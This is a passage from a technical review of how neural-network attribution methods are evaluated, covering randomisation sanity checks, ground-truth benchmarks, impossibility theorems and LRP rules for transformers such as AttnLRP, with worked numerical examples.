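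The experiments show that guided backpropagation maps can contain information about what a network has learned. But the revised test is easy to pass, because a method fails only if the average difference between its maps for the trained network and for a random one is zero. Yona and Greenfeld themselves worry that this condition is too weak to tell methods apart.

The result of a randomisation test also depends on the kind of data. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* compared integrated gradients with and without multiplication by the input. On the image classifier Inception, dropping the multiplication nearly halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps. On a BERT language model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the maps from both versions changed almost completely, with a median cosine similarity near zero.

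The paper explains that the numbers representing a word have no spatial pattern comparable to an outline. Each word's score is also a sum over these numbers, and the positive and negative values largely cancel. The paper concludes that maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images, but its main comparison uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The typical Spearman correlation, which was computed for both, was near zero in each case. The difference may therefore come largely from SSIM's sensitivity to outlines.

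Randomising the weights can also make a map describe its network less accurately. When integrated gradients included the multiplication by the input, its error in predicting the change in output between the reference input and the image rose from about 2.8 to a peak of over 12 million as the researchers randomised Inception's layers from the top down. Part of this rise may come from larger outputs, since the error isn't scaled to their size. But the error fell when the researchers replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function, which supports their view that the random network's gradient changes too abruptly for the usual approximation of the integral. So some of the change in the map may be numerical error.

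### Randomising from the bottom up

Binder and colleagues suggest randomising from the input upwards instead, because this destroys the strong activations that otherwise persist. Hedström and colleagues tried both orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to chance after one step in either order, but SSIM fell faster when randomisation started at the input, and it differed less between methods. The maps from guided backpropagation and the positive-only rule, which had seemed almost unaffected, now changed clearly. The ranking of the methods shifted only slightly.

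Hedström and colleagues prefer the bottom-up order because it disrupts more of the computation. They randomised only the first or only the last layer and examined LRP-ε maps of an intermediate layer and of the output. Randomising the first layer changed both maps, while randomising the last changed only the output map. The intermediate map could not change in that case, because the last layer plays no part in computing an intermediate one.

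Randomising from the bottom up removes the unfair advantage of intact lower layers, but it no longer detects the fault that matrix analysis predicts. In the earlier two-unit example, ten layers turned the relevance of either class into (0.5, 0.5). If randomisation changes the fractions in the lowest layer so that one unit passes down (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.7, 0.3), the map becomes (0.8, 0.2) for both classes. The map has changed, as the test requires, but it still does not distinguish the classes. Only randomising the upper layers, or comparing classes, would reveal this.

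The order can affect the result for other methods too. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports Spearman correlations for an explanation method that runs the network on many masked copies of an image. At the fourth layer, the correlation was 0.02 in the top-down test and −0.18 in the bottom-up test, but 0.92 when only that layer was randomised. Both cascades had already changed other layers by then, so their low correlations aren't evidence that the map depends on the fourth layer.

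### Comparing entropy instead of maps

Hedström and colleagues' efficient randomisation test avoids both the layer order and the similarity measure. It computes one map for the trained network and one for a fully random copy, and sorts the scores of each map into B bins, here 100. The entropy of a map is

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The test result is the relative rise in entropy:

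q = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

The test assumes that a faithful map becomes less orderly when the network's weights are randomised. With four bins, a trained network's map might have 70% of its scores in one bin and 10% in each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the randomised network's scores are spread evenly across the bins, the entropy is 1.39 and q is 0.47.

The test handles noise better than SSIM does. As a control, Hedström and colleagues included a method that draws every score at random. Its two maps have nearly the same entropy, so q is close to zero, whereas SSIM would give it an almost perfect result. The control ranked lower on the efficient test than on the original one, but LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad scored slightly below it in some settings.

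The rankings of the ten real methods also changed greatly. Guided backpropagation moved above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the best-known result of Adebayo and colleagues. No method was best in all four combinations of network and dataset.

The efficient test measures whether training makes a method's maps more orderly, so this result doesn't show that guided backpropagation depends more on the weights. Entropy ignores where the scores are. When the small network's gradient goes from (5, −5) to (−5, 5), both scores change sign, but the entropy is the same and q is 0. A plain gradient that looks like noise before and after randomisation would also score near zero, even if the value of every pixel had changed.

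Hedström and colleagues scored the reliability of all three tests on the combined scale that Klotz and colleagues later used for satellite images. A score of 1 is perfect. The table averages the scores over four sets of attribution methods.

| Network and data | Original test | Smooth test | Efficient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| LeNet, Fashion MNIST | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
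| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The efficient test came first in nine of the 16 comparisons, the smooth test in seven, and the original test in none. But the improvement is clear only on MNIST, and on ImageNet the differences are mostly smaller than the variation between runs. Klotz and colleagues found that randomisation metrics, including the efficient test, were more stable than most other metrics on satellite images. They attribute this to the metrics' weak dependence on the input data.

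### Pass or fail, and for which layers

Binder and colleagues agree that a map should depend on the weights, but they object to treating the method whose maps change most under randomisation as the best one. They recommend using the similarity score only to check whether randomisation has an effect. In the conference version of their paper, they add that tuning an attribution method to do well on the test could select settings that produce more noise.

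Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method they tested passes in this sense, including guided backpropagation and the positive-only rule. This is true, but the test is very easy to pass, because a map passes if any trained weight affects it, and so does a map drawn at random. The result is more informative when we know which layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation passes when all of VGG-16 is randomised but fails when only the last layer is.

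Deciding whether a method passes also requires an estimate of how similar the maps from the trained and randomised networks should be. Binder and colleagues suggest leaving out features that the lower layers ignore and subtracting the part of the map that passes through skip connections. They acknowledge that these corrections have to suit each architecture. *GNN-VIEW* uses a simpler safeguard, a comparison with the input. For each prediction, it shows the random network whose map is most similar to the trained network's, which is the least favourable case. The results were stable across 50 random targets and the 50 with the largest errors, and gradient × input and integrated gradients both did well.

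Another safeguard is to check that the map stays the same when the input is shifted and the model is adjusted to cancel the shift. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a test of this kind by Kindermans and colleagues. In the small network, adding 1 to x₁ and adjusting the hidden biases by −2 and 1 leaves every activation unchanged. The gradient stays at (5, −5), but gradient × input goes from (10, −5) to (15, −5) because it still uses zero as the reference point for x₁. A random map would fail this test, although it scores almost perfectly on the original randomisation test.

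Recent papers still interpret the results differently. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the original top-down order and absolute correlations, and takes low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but low similarity shows only that the weights affect the map. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticisms by Binder and colleagues and treats the test as one diagnostic among several. It randomised the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and examined SplitLRP, a variant of LRP for networks rewritten as the difference of two convex functions. Spearman correlation was about 1.00 and HOG similarity about 0.99, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. Since the order of the scores hardly changed, the low SSIM probably reflects differences in brightness or contrast, and a paper reporting only SSIM could have presented this as a pass.

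*Playing the Network Backward* compares the backward calculations instead of the maps. It treats relevance as travelling along random routes through the network and measures the Hellinger distance between two probability distributions over routes, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no route in common. This distance distinguishes trained from randomised networks even where their maps look alike. In the two-unit example, routes that start at different units have a distance of 1, although both classes end with the map (0.5, 0.5). The distance can show that the weights affected the calculation, but someone who sees only the map cannot detect this.

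Researchers also disagree about which result to discount when the two kinds of test conflict. Binder and colleagues took good perturbation scores as a reason to doubt the randomisation test. *qZACH-ViT* instead treats the strong perturbation scores of RISE and a form of attention rollout, two of the methods it compares, with caution, because their maps had a cosine similarity near 1 after full randomisation. However, the patch rankings of both methods did deteriorate, as did those of the paper's own maps, so the case against the two methods is weaker than it appears from the cosine values alone.

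## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

A randomisation test can show that a map doesn't depend on part of a network, but it can't show that the map is correct. To test that, researchers need cases where they already know what the map should look like. Some use models simple enough to analyse completely. Some make changes that don't affect a model's predictions and check whether the maps stay the same. Others plant a cause of the model's predictions in the training data and check whether the maps highlight it.

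### A signal and a distractor

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, argue that an attribution method should at least explain a linear model correctly. In their example, x₁ is a signal plus a distractor, and x₂ is the distractor alone. A model trained to recover the signal learns to compute x₁ − x₂, which cancels the distractor.

If the signal is 1 and the distractor is 5, the input is (6, 5) and the output is 1. The methods explain this output as follows.

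| Method | Map at (6, 5) |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, DeconvNet, guided backpropagation | (1, −1) |
| Gradient × input, LRP-0 | (6, −5) |
| w² rule | (½, ½) |
| Positive-only rule | (1, 0) |
| PatternAttribution | (1, 0) |

Kindermans and colleagues consider (1, 0) correct, because x₂ carries no signal. The distractor cancels in the forward pass, but it adds 5 to one score and −5 to the other when each weight is multiplied by its input. They attribute the noise in LRP-0 maps of deep networks to this effect.

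The positive-only rule's correct answer depends on the value of the distractor. If the distractor is −5, the input is (−4, −5), and x₂ receives the whole score because it makes the only positive contribution. Integrated gradients would also give (1, 0) with a reference input of (5, 5), but choosing that reference requires knowing the distractor. PatternAttribution, proposed by Kindermans and colleagues, estimates from the training data how each feature varies with the output. Since x₂ doesn't vary with the signal, it scores zero for any distractor.

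The map (6, −5) nevertheless describes the model correctly. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 6, and setting x₂ to 0 raises it by 5. Nothing in the model itself makes (1, 0) the correct map. Suppose x₁ were the distractor and x₂ were the distractor minus the signal. The best model would still be x₁ − x₂, and the input (6, 5) would still give 1. But only x₂ would contain the signal, so by the same standard the correct map would be (0, 1).

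Which map is useful therefore depends on the question. Someone who wants to learn from a classifier where a disease shows up in a scan needs (1, 0). Faithfulness is about which regions the classifier depends on, and the map that shows this is (6, −5), because the model uses x₂ and would fail without it.

The example also shows that the plain gradient is a limited guide to the data. If the distractor added twice as much to x₂ as to x₁, the model would need weights of 1 and −½, even though the signal had not changed. Kindermans and colleagues found signs of the same effect in VGG-16, where directions learned from the data captured more of the information in a unit's input than the unit's weights did. PatternAttribution handles the linear case correctly, but Sixt and colleagues found that its maps for deep networks barely depend on the upper layers.

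### Shifting every input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) introduced the test shown earlier on the small network, which shifts the input and adjusts the model to cancel the shift. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a copy for pixel values from −1 to 0. In the copy, they changed each first-layer bias from b to b − w·m to cancel the shift m.

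The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient × input and LRP-0 gave different ones. Integrated gradients gave different maps with an all-zero reference input but identical maps with a black one, because the value of black shifted from 0 to −1 along with the digits. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it averaged did.

Kindermans and colleagues also used an image as the shift, adding a checkerboard to every digit and adjusting the biases to cancel it. This constant distractor still appeared in the maps from gradient × input, LRP-0 and integrated gradients, even when integrated gradients used the black reference. Among the contribution methods, only PatternAttribution was unaffected.

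These failures come from the reference input. If the reference shifts along with the image, integrated gradients gives the same scores as before, because the distance between the two inputs and the gradients along the path stay the same. Under the checkerboard shift, a black reference image becomes the checkerboard itself. The experiment shows that zero has no special meaning as a reference, so an ordinary preprocessing step such as subtracting the average pixel value can change a map without changing any prediction. It doesn't show that contribution scores are wrong once the reference is fixed.

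### Adding the same function to every logit

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can be any function g(x) of the input. Adding g(x) preserves all the predictions but adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient.

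In the small network at x = (2, 1), adding 5x₂ − 5x₁ to both logits changes them from 5 and 1 to 0 and −4. The probability of class A is still about 98%, but its logit's gradient goes from (5, −5) to (0, 0), so the map is blank. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) carries out this kind of attack on VGG-19. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class, while those computed from its probabilities did not change.

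The altered logit is a different function, and the blank map describes it correctly. But the prediction depends on how the logits compare, so a map of one logit doesn't explain it. The gradient of A − B is (11, −18) before and after the change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that the gradients of the probabilities are also unchanged. With two classes, the probability's gradient is the gradient of A − B times a factor, here about 0.018. Explaining a probability or a difference loses the advantage that Simonyan and colleagues saw in logits, that each concerns only its own class.

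The usual training loss is the same for every g, so it is unclear why gradient maps of ordinary networks have any recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also encode how typical an image is of each class. They tested this on a ResNet for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by adding a training term that strengthens this encoding. Gradient maps became more structured and scored better, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Weakening the encoding made the maps less structured and lowered their scores. A clear gradient map may therefore partly show what a network has learned about the appearance of images rather than how it tells the classes apart.

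Perturbation tests that measure the drop in a logit have the same weakness, because g changes both that drop and the map. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the probability or the accuracy instead.

### Redrawing the map with a small change to the image

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, left the network alone and changed the image. They searched for an image x′ close to the original x that minimises

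‖M(x′) − T‖² + γ‖S(x′) − S(x)‖²

where M is the attribution map, T is a map they chose in advance and S is the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output the same.

They applied this to VGG-16 with 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP with the positive-only rule and the bounded-input rule for pixels. For every method, they could make hard-to-see changes to a photograph of a dog that gave it the map of a cat, and the predicted class never changed. The map for one manipulated image contained a written sentence stating that the explanation was manipulated.

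The positive-only rule was as easy to manipulate as the others, although its maps barely depend on the upper layers. This is consistent with the matrix analysis, because the maps still depend on activations in the lower layers, which a change to the image can alter.

Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the effect, for the plain gradient, to the shape of the surface on which the output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can change the gradient's direction greatly. A ReLU network's surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. In the small network, logit A is 9.995 at (3, 1.001) and 10.002 at (3, 0.999), but h₂ is on at the first point and off at the second, so the gradient changes from (5, −5) to (4, −2).

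Their remedy is to compute the map on a copy of the network in which a smooth function replaces each ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

A small β rounds off the kinks, and Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the gradient's direction can then change only by an amount proportional to β and to the distance along the surface. With β = 1, the gradient is about (4.5, −3.5) at both points. Lowering β restored the original maps of manipulated photographs for all six methods. It requires one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target it directly, but they found this considerably harder.

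It is less clear that the map should have stayed the same. A network can produce equal outputs for two inputs while being sensitive to different pixels in each, and the plain gradient then correctly shows the difference. The smoothed map, like SmoothGrad's, describes a slightly different network. The experiment does rule out using a map to certify an image from someone with a motive to deceive.

### Benchmarks with planted causes

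Most photographs don't come with a record of what a network should have used, so some researchers generate images for which this is known. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 coloured objects on a grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. For 39,761 simple questions, a single object contains the answer, and a good map should concentrate on that object.

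The benchmark uses two metrics. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that lies on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K top-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. The 12-layer network, designed before transformers became common in vision, answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the results below cover those correct answers. The last column includes only targets of more than 1,000 pixels.

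| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (positive-only, with the bounded-input rule for pixels) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Positive-only rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
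| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

LRP's lead over the plain gradient shrinks from 0.36 to 0.09 on large targets, so most of it comes from objects that are small or partly hidden. The result also depends on which LRP rules are used. Using LRP-ε in every layer did very poorly, as its similarity to gradient × input would suggest.

All of these scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each method's settings by their results on the same questions. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with an average colour as its reference input but only 0.27 with black. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings that Smilkov and colleagues recommend. The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers used the chosen settings on more complex questions, though these were about the same images.

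The ranking is almost the reverse of the randomisation results, in which the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed while guided backpropagation and the positive-only rule did badly. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* takes this as evidence against the randomisation tests, and suggests that the convergence found by Sixt and colleagues may matter only in networks with very many layers. Depth is unlikely to explain the difference, since Sixt and colleagues observed almost complete convergence in a six-layer network.

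A better explanation is that the benchmark varies the question, whereas Sixt and colleagues varied the logit being explained. The question is an input that changes the activations in the layers that combine it with the image. The positive-only rule uses those activations, so its map can change with the question even if it would be the same whichever answer was explained. A test for convergence would have required explaining two different answers to one question, such as "metal" and "rubber", and comparing the maps.

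The same design explains much of Grad-CAM's failure. The convolutional layers process the image before the question enters the network, so their feature maps are the same for every question. Only the gradient at each position indicates which object the question concerns, but Grad-CAM averages it over all positions.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) uses 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species, designed to differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. The software that draws the birds can also leave out a part, so a test can measure how much the classifier depends on something people recognise, such as the beak, without covering it with a grey square.

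Other benchmarks alter existing data. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modify datasets so that they know which features a model has to use. They find deficiencies in saliency maps and in two methods for text, and recommend that new methods pass such tests before anyone relies on them. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, uses pairs of models similar to Yona and Greenfeld's shape and digit networks, where a feature is known to matter more to one model than to the other. Some methods were more prone than others to false positives, giving high scores to features that mattered little.

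### What a planted cause assumes about the model

Adding a known feature to the images gives a test a right answer only if the model uses that feature. Suppose researchers shuffle the labels of a set of photographs and then put a watermark on every image labelled "1". If a model correctly labels new images made in the same way, it must be using the watermark, because nothing else predicts the label. If the researchers had kept the original labels and added the watermark, the model could be just as accurate while ignoring it. A faithful map would then assign the watermark no relevance, and the benchmark would count this as an error.

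Even in the shuffled case, the right map is clear for only half the images. The evidence for the label "0" is that the watermark is missing, and it isn't obvious which pixels should receive credit for that. Good accuracy also doesn't show which part of the watermark the model detects, so a map that marks one corner may be more faithful than one that marks the whole watermark.

The CLEVR-XAI researchers checked their assumption that relevance should fall on the target object by using questions about colour, whose answers can only come from that object. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, which suggests that the network uses the target in much the same way for the other questions. But to find a tiny cyan sphere, for example, a network may also have to rule out the other objects. Relevance on those objects would then be correct but would still lower a method's score.

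Scoring a map by its overlap with a target also favours Kindermans and colleagues' answer to the distractor problem. Let x₁ be the target in their example. Squaring the scores to remove their signs, an option in CLEVR-XAI, gives gradient × input a mass accuracy of 36/(36 + 25) = 0.59 and the positive-only map a mass accuracy of 1. Gradient × input would score lower even though it correctly shows that the model uses x₂.

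A more basic problem arises when two features always occur together. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the data, the models x₁, x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ give the same output for every realistic input, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). Researchers cannot determine from accuracy which of these models the training produced. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a dishonest developer can exploit this, because a model's derivatives in directions that lead away from realistic inputs can take any value without affecting its outputs on the data.

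An honest developer meets the same problem when retraining a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If one training run produces a model that outputs x₁ and the next produces a model that outputs x₂, a faithful ranking has to put x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other.

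*AttributionLab* (2023) uses a synthetic network and synthetic data, so there is no need to guess what the model has learned. It acknowledges that this setting may look primitive next to real networks and data, but treats it as a laboratory check before a method goes into use. The earlier example ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂), in which x₂ has no effect, is a test of the same kind. LRP-0 passes it, but the positive-only rule, which did best on CLEVR-XAI, fails.

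### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can predict from a map what the model does when one feature changes a little. Anyone can measure the right answer by running the model, so they don't need to plant a cause either.

The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over all possible sets of other features.

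Two functions of a single feature are enough to show the idea. Let the reference input be 0 and the actual input 2.

| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 2 | Slope at 2 | Complete method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the change in output from the reference input, which is 1 for both functions. Yet raising x from 2 increases the first function and decreases the second, so a user cannot tell from the score whether to raise or lower x. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

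The general result concerns any test that uses the score to decide between two ways the model might behave near the input. Its sensitivity is its chance of detecting the second behaviour when that is the true one, and its specificity is its chance of not reporting it when the first is true. Both refer to the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

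which a coin flip also achieves.

The proof assumes that the feature's reference value lies outside the range of changes being asked about or, for a method with many reference inputs, that some of the reference values do. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and vary as needed elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and most methods give the right answer for linear models.

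The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, if the changes are small enough. The theorem doesn't cover LRP-0 either, because LRP-0 equals gradient × input on a ReLU network and loses completeness once the network has biases. In the table, it would give 2 and −2, which have the right signs. The other LRP rules depend on both how the network is built and the function it computes, so the theorem doesn't settle their case.

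Integrated gradients was never meant to answer such questions, since it measures contribution relative to a reference and the questions concern local sensitivity. The theorem is best read as a proof that measuring contribution cannot replace measuring sensitivity. But people do make this substitution. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

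A guarantee about the least favourable model might also be a poor guide to typical ones. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, then tested how well the maps predicted the direction of the effect and whether it would be unusually large. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance almost everywhere. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests varied single pixels, which rarely matter on their own, so the results are weak evidence about how well a map identifies regions.

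Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. They calculate that, for ten pixels where a watermark might appear, about 20,000 runs would detect at least 90% of the models that respond to the watermark, with no false alarms. This assumes that the output cannot change faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method works for checking a specific suspicion but not for searching a whole image.

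## Results on transformers and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks, whose layers compute weighted sums and apply ReLUs. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply activations by one another and divide them by their standard deviation. The LRP rules for ReLU networks do not cover these operations, and gradient × input no longer sums to the output in networks that use them.

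A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives an attention score, and the softmax turns each token's scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The layer outputs the average of the values, using these weights. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a group of activations and divides them by their standard deviation. Many recent language models also contain gated products, in which one activation multiplies another.

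### Why gradient × input no longer adds up

In the small ReLU network, the gradient × input scores added up to the logit because doubling the input doubled the logit. Doubling the inputs of a layer normalisation also doubles their standard deviation, so the output stays the same and the scores at its inputs must add up to zero. In practice, the software adds a small constant ε to the variance, so the total is close to zero but not exactly zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues prove in *XAI for Transformers* (2022) that the total below the layer is the total above it times 1 − Var/(ε + Var).

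Suppose the inputs are (5, 2, −1), with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.45. The first output is (5 − 2)/2.45 = 1.22. The table compares two ways of explaining this output with the drop from setting each input to 0.

| | x₁ = 5 | x₂ = 2 | x₃ = −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.34 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Standard deviation held constant | 1.36 | −0.27 | 0.14 | 1.22 |
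| Actual drop | 1.49 | −0.17 | −0.07 | |

Gradient × input greatly understates the relevance of x₁ because a small increase in x₁ also raises the standard deviation, which cancels most of the increase's effect on the output. Removing x₁, however, changes the output a lot. Holding the standard deviation constant gives x₁ nearly the right score and restores the total, though it gets the sign of x₃ wrong.

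Products cause the opposite error, because gradient × input gives each of the two factors the whole product, so the scores add up to twice the output. In an attention layer, the softmax complicates this. Ali and colleagues show that the gap between the summed scores and the output then depends on how the attention scores vary together with the token representations. In a transformer they trained on MNIST digits, the sum of the gradient × input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output.

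### Holding attention weights and scales constant

Ali and colleagues propose treating the attention weights and the normalisation's standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. Each layer is then a weighted sum, so LRP-0 applies. Later papers call the attention rule the AH-rule or CP-LRP. The method takes little code because it only requires blocking the gradient at these two places and then computing gradient × input.

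They tested the rules on nine datasets of text, molecules and digits. Starting from an empty input, they restored the tokens or other parts from most to least relevant and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. The table shows results for five of the datasets.

| Data | Random order | Gradient × input | Attention rule only | Normalisation rule only | Both rules |
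|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Emotions in tweets | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| BACE molecules | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| MNIST digits | 0.324 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

The two rules together beat gradient × input on all nine datasets. They also did better when the least relevant parts were removed first, with a logit error of 1.56 compared with 2.10 on SST-2, and 0.65 compared with 0.87 on IMDB.

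The normalisation rule alone produced 79% to 98% of the improvement in the first test, depending on the dataset. The attention rule alone did slightly worse than gradient × input on IMDB and BACE. Unmodified gradient × input is therefore a weak baseline for these transformers, since a new method could beat it just by handling normalisation better. A more demanding comparison would also include gradient × input with the standard deviation held constant.

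These models were small by current standards, and the method compared as LRP used LRP rules for only part of the network. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations had no LRP rule for the activation functions in the blocks between attention layers, so they used the ordinary gradient there.

### Splitting relevance across a product

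If the attention weights are constants, queries and keys get no relevance. The map then can't show that a token mattered because it directed attention to another token. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, add rules for these routes. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For the softmax, it uses a Taylor expansion at the actual input:

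Rᵢ(score) = zᵢ · (Rᵢ(weight) − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ(weight))

Here zᵢ is an attention score and sᵢ is the attention weight that the softmax computes from it. AttnLRP uses LRP-ε for weighted sums and passes relevance through activation functions unchanged. It uses LRP-γ only in image transformers, because Achtibat and colleagues saw strong noise there but none in language models.

Suppose a token has attention scores of 1.1 and 0 for two other tokens, which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values of those two tokens are 4 and 8, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. The methods explain this output as follows.

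| | Value 4 | Value 8 | Score 1.1 | Score 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | 2 | −0.82 | 0 | 4.18 |
| Attention weights held constant | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1 | −0.41 | 0 | 2.09 |
| Actual drop when set to 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | |

Only the rule with constant weights preserves the total, but it doesn't capture the effect of the first score. That score directs attention to the smaller value, so setting it to 0 would raise the output to 6. AttnLRP captures this effect but loses more than half of the total. Achtibat and colleagues accept the loss because a softmax over N zeros still outputs 1/N for each, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs. They assign that part to a hidden bias.

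AttnLRP's scores in this table are exactly half those of gradient × input. AttnLRP halves the relevance again when it propagates it back through the product of query and key. Within an attention layer, it therefore amounts to gradient × input with a weight of ½ on the route through the values and ¼ on the routes through the queries and the keys. The skip connection around the layer keeps its full weight. The two methods give different maps because AttnLRP weights these routes differently and has its own rules for normalisation and activation functions.

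*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting relevance equally at each multiplication makes the scores depend on how the code groups a product. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, software that multiplies 2 by 3 first gives the three factors scores of 6, 6 and 12, while software that multiplies 3 by 4 first gives 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one factor to zero lowers the output by 24, so the unequal scores don't reflect any difference in the factors' effects. Gradient × input gives each factor 24, which correctly predicts all three drops, but these scores sum to 72 rather than 24, so faithfulness can conflict with conservation.

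### Comparisons of the two attention rules

Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and image transformers. They found that those two methods failed to reduce noise in large transformers. The language models all date from 2023 or earlier.

You et al. reached a different ranking by using leave-one-out scores as the standard. These scores record how much the output changes when one token is removed. On BERT, a language model from 2018, holding the attention weights constant matched these scores better than AttnLRP did, for both SST and IMDB film reviews. AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests, which restore or remove many tokens in sequence, so the ranking depends on the intervention, as it does for convolutional networks.

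You et al. also switched between the two rules one layer at a time. Holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's treatment could do better in the early ones. They suspect that AttnLRP's expansion of the softmax causes its weaker results in the middle and later layers. When a token's attention scores are large but similar, its attention is spread evenly, and the effect of small changes around that point is a poor guide to the effect of removing an input.

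Only the product rule in AttnLRP conserves relevance locally, although all of its rules are described as doing so. The loss at the softmax can be large. On image transformers, *HiLRP* (2026) found that AttnLRP kept only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 when attention weights were treated as constant. AttnLRP localised objects better on ViT-B, a standard image transformer, but *HiLRP* uses constant weights by default to conserve relevance. Neither localisation nor conservation establishes which rule is more faithful.

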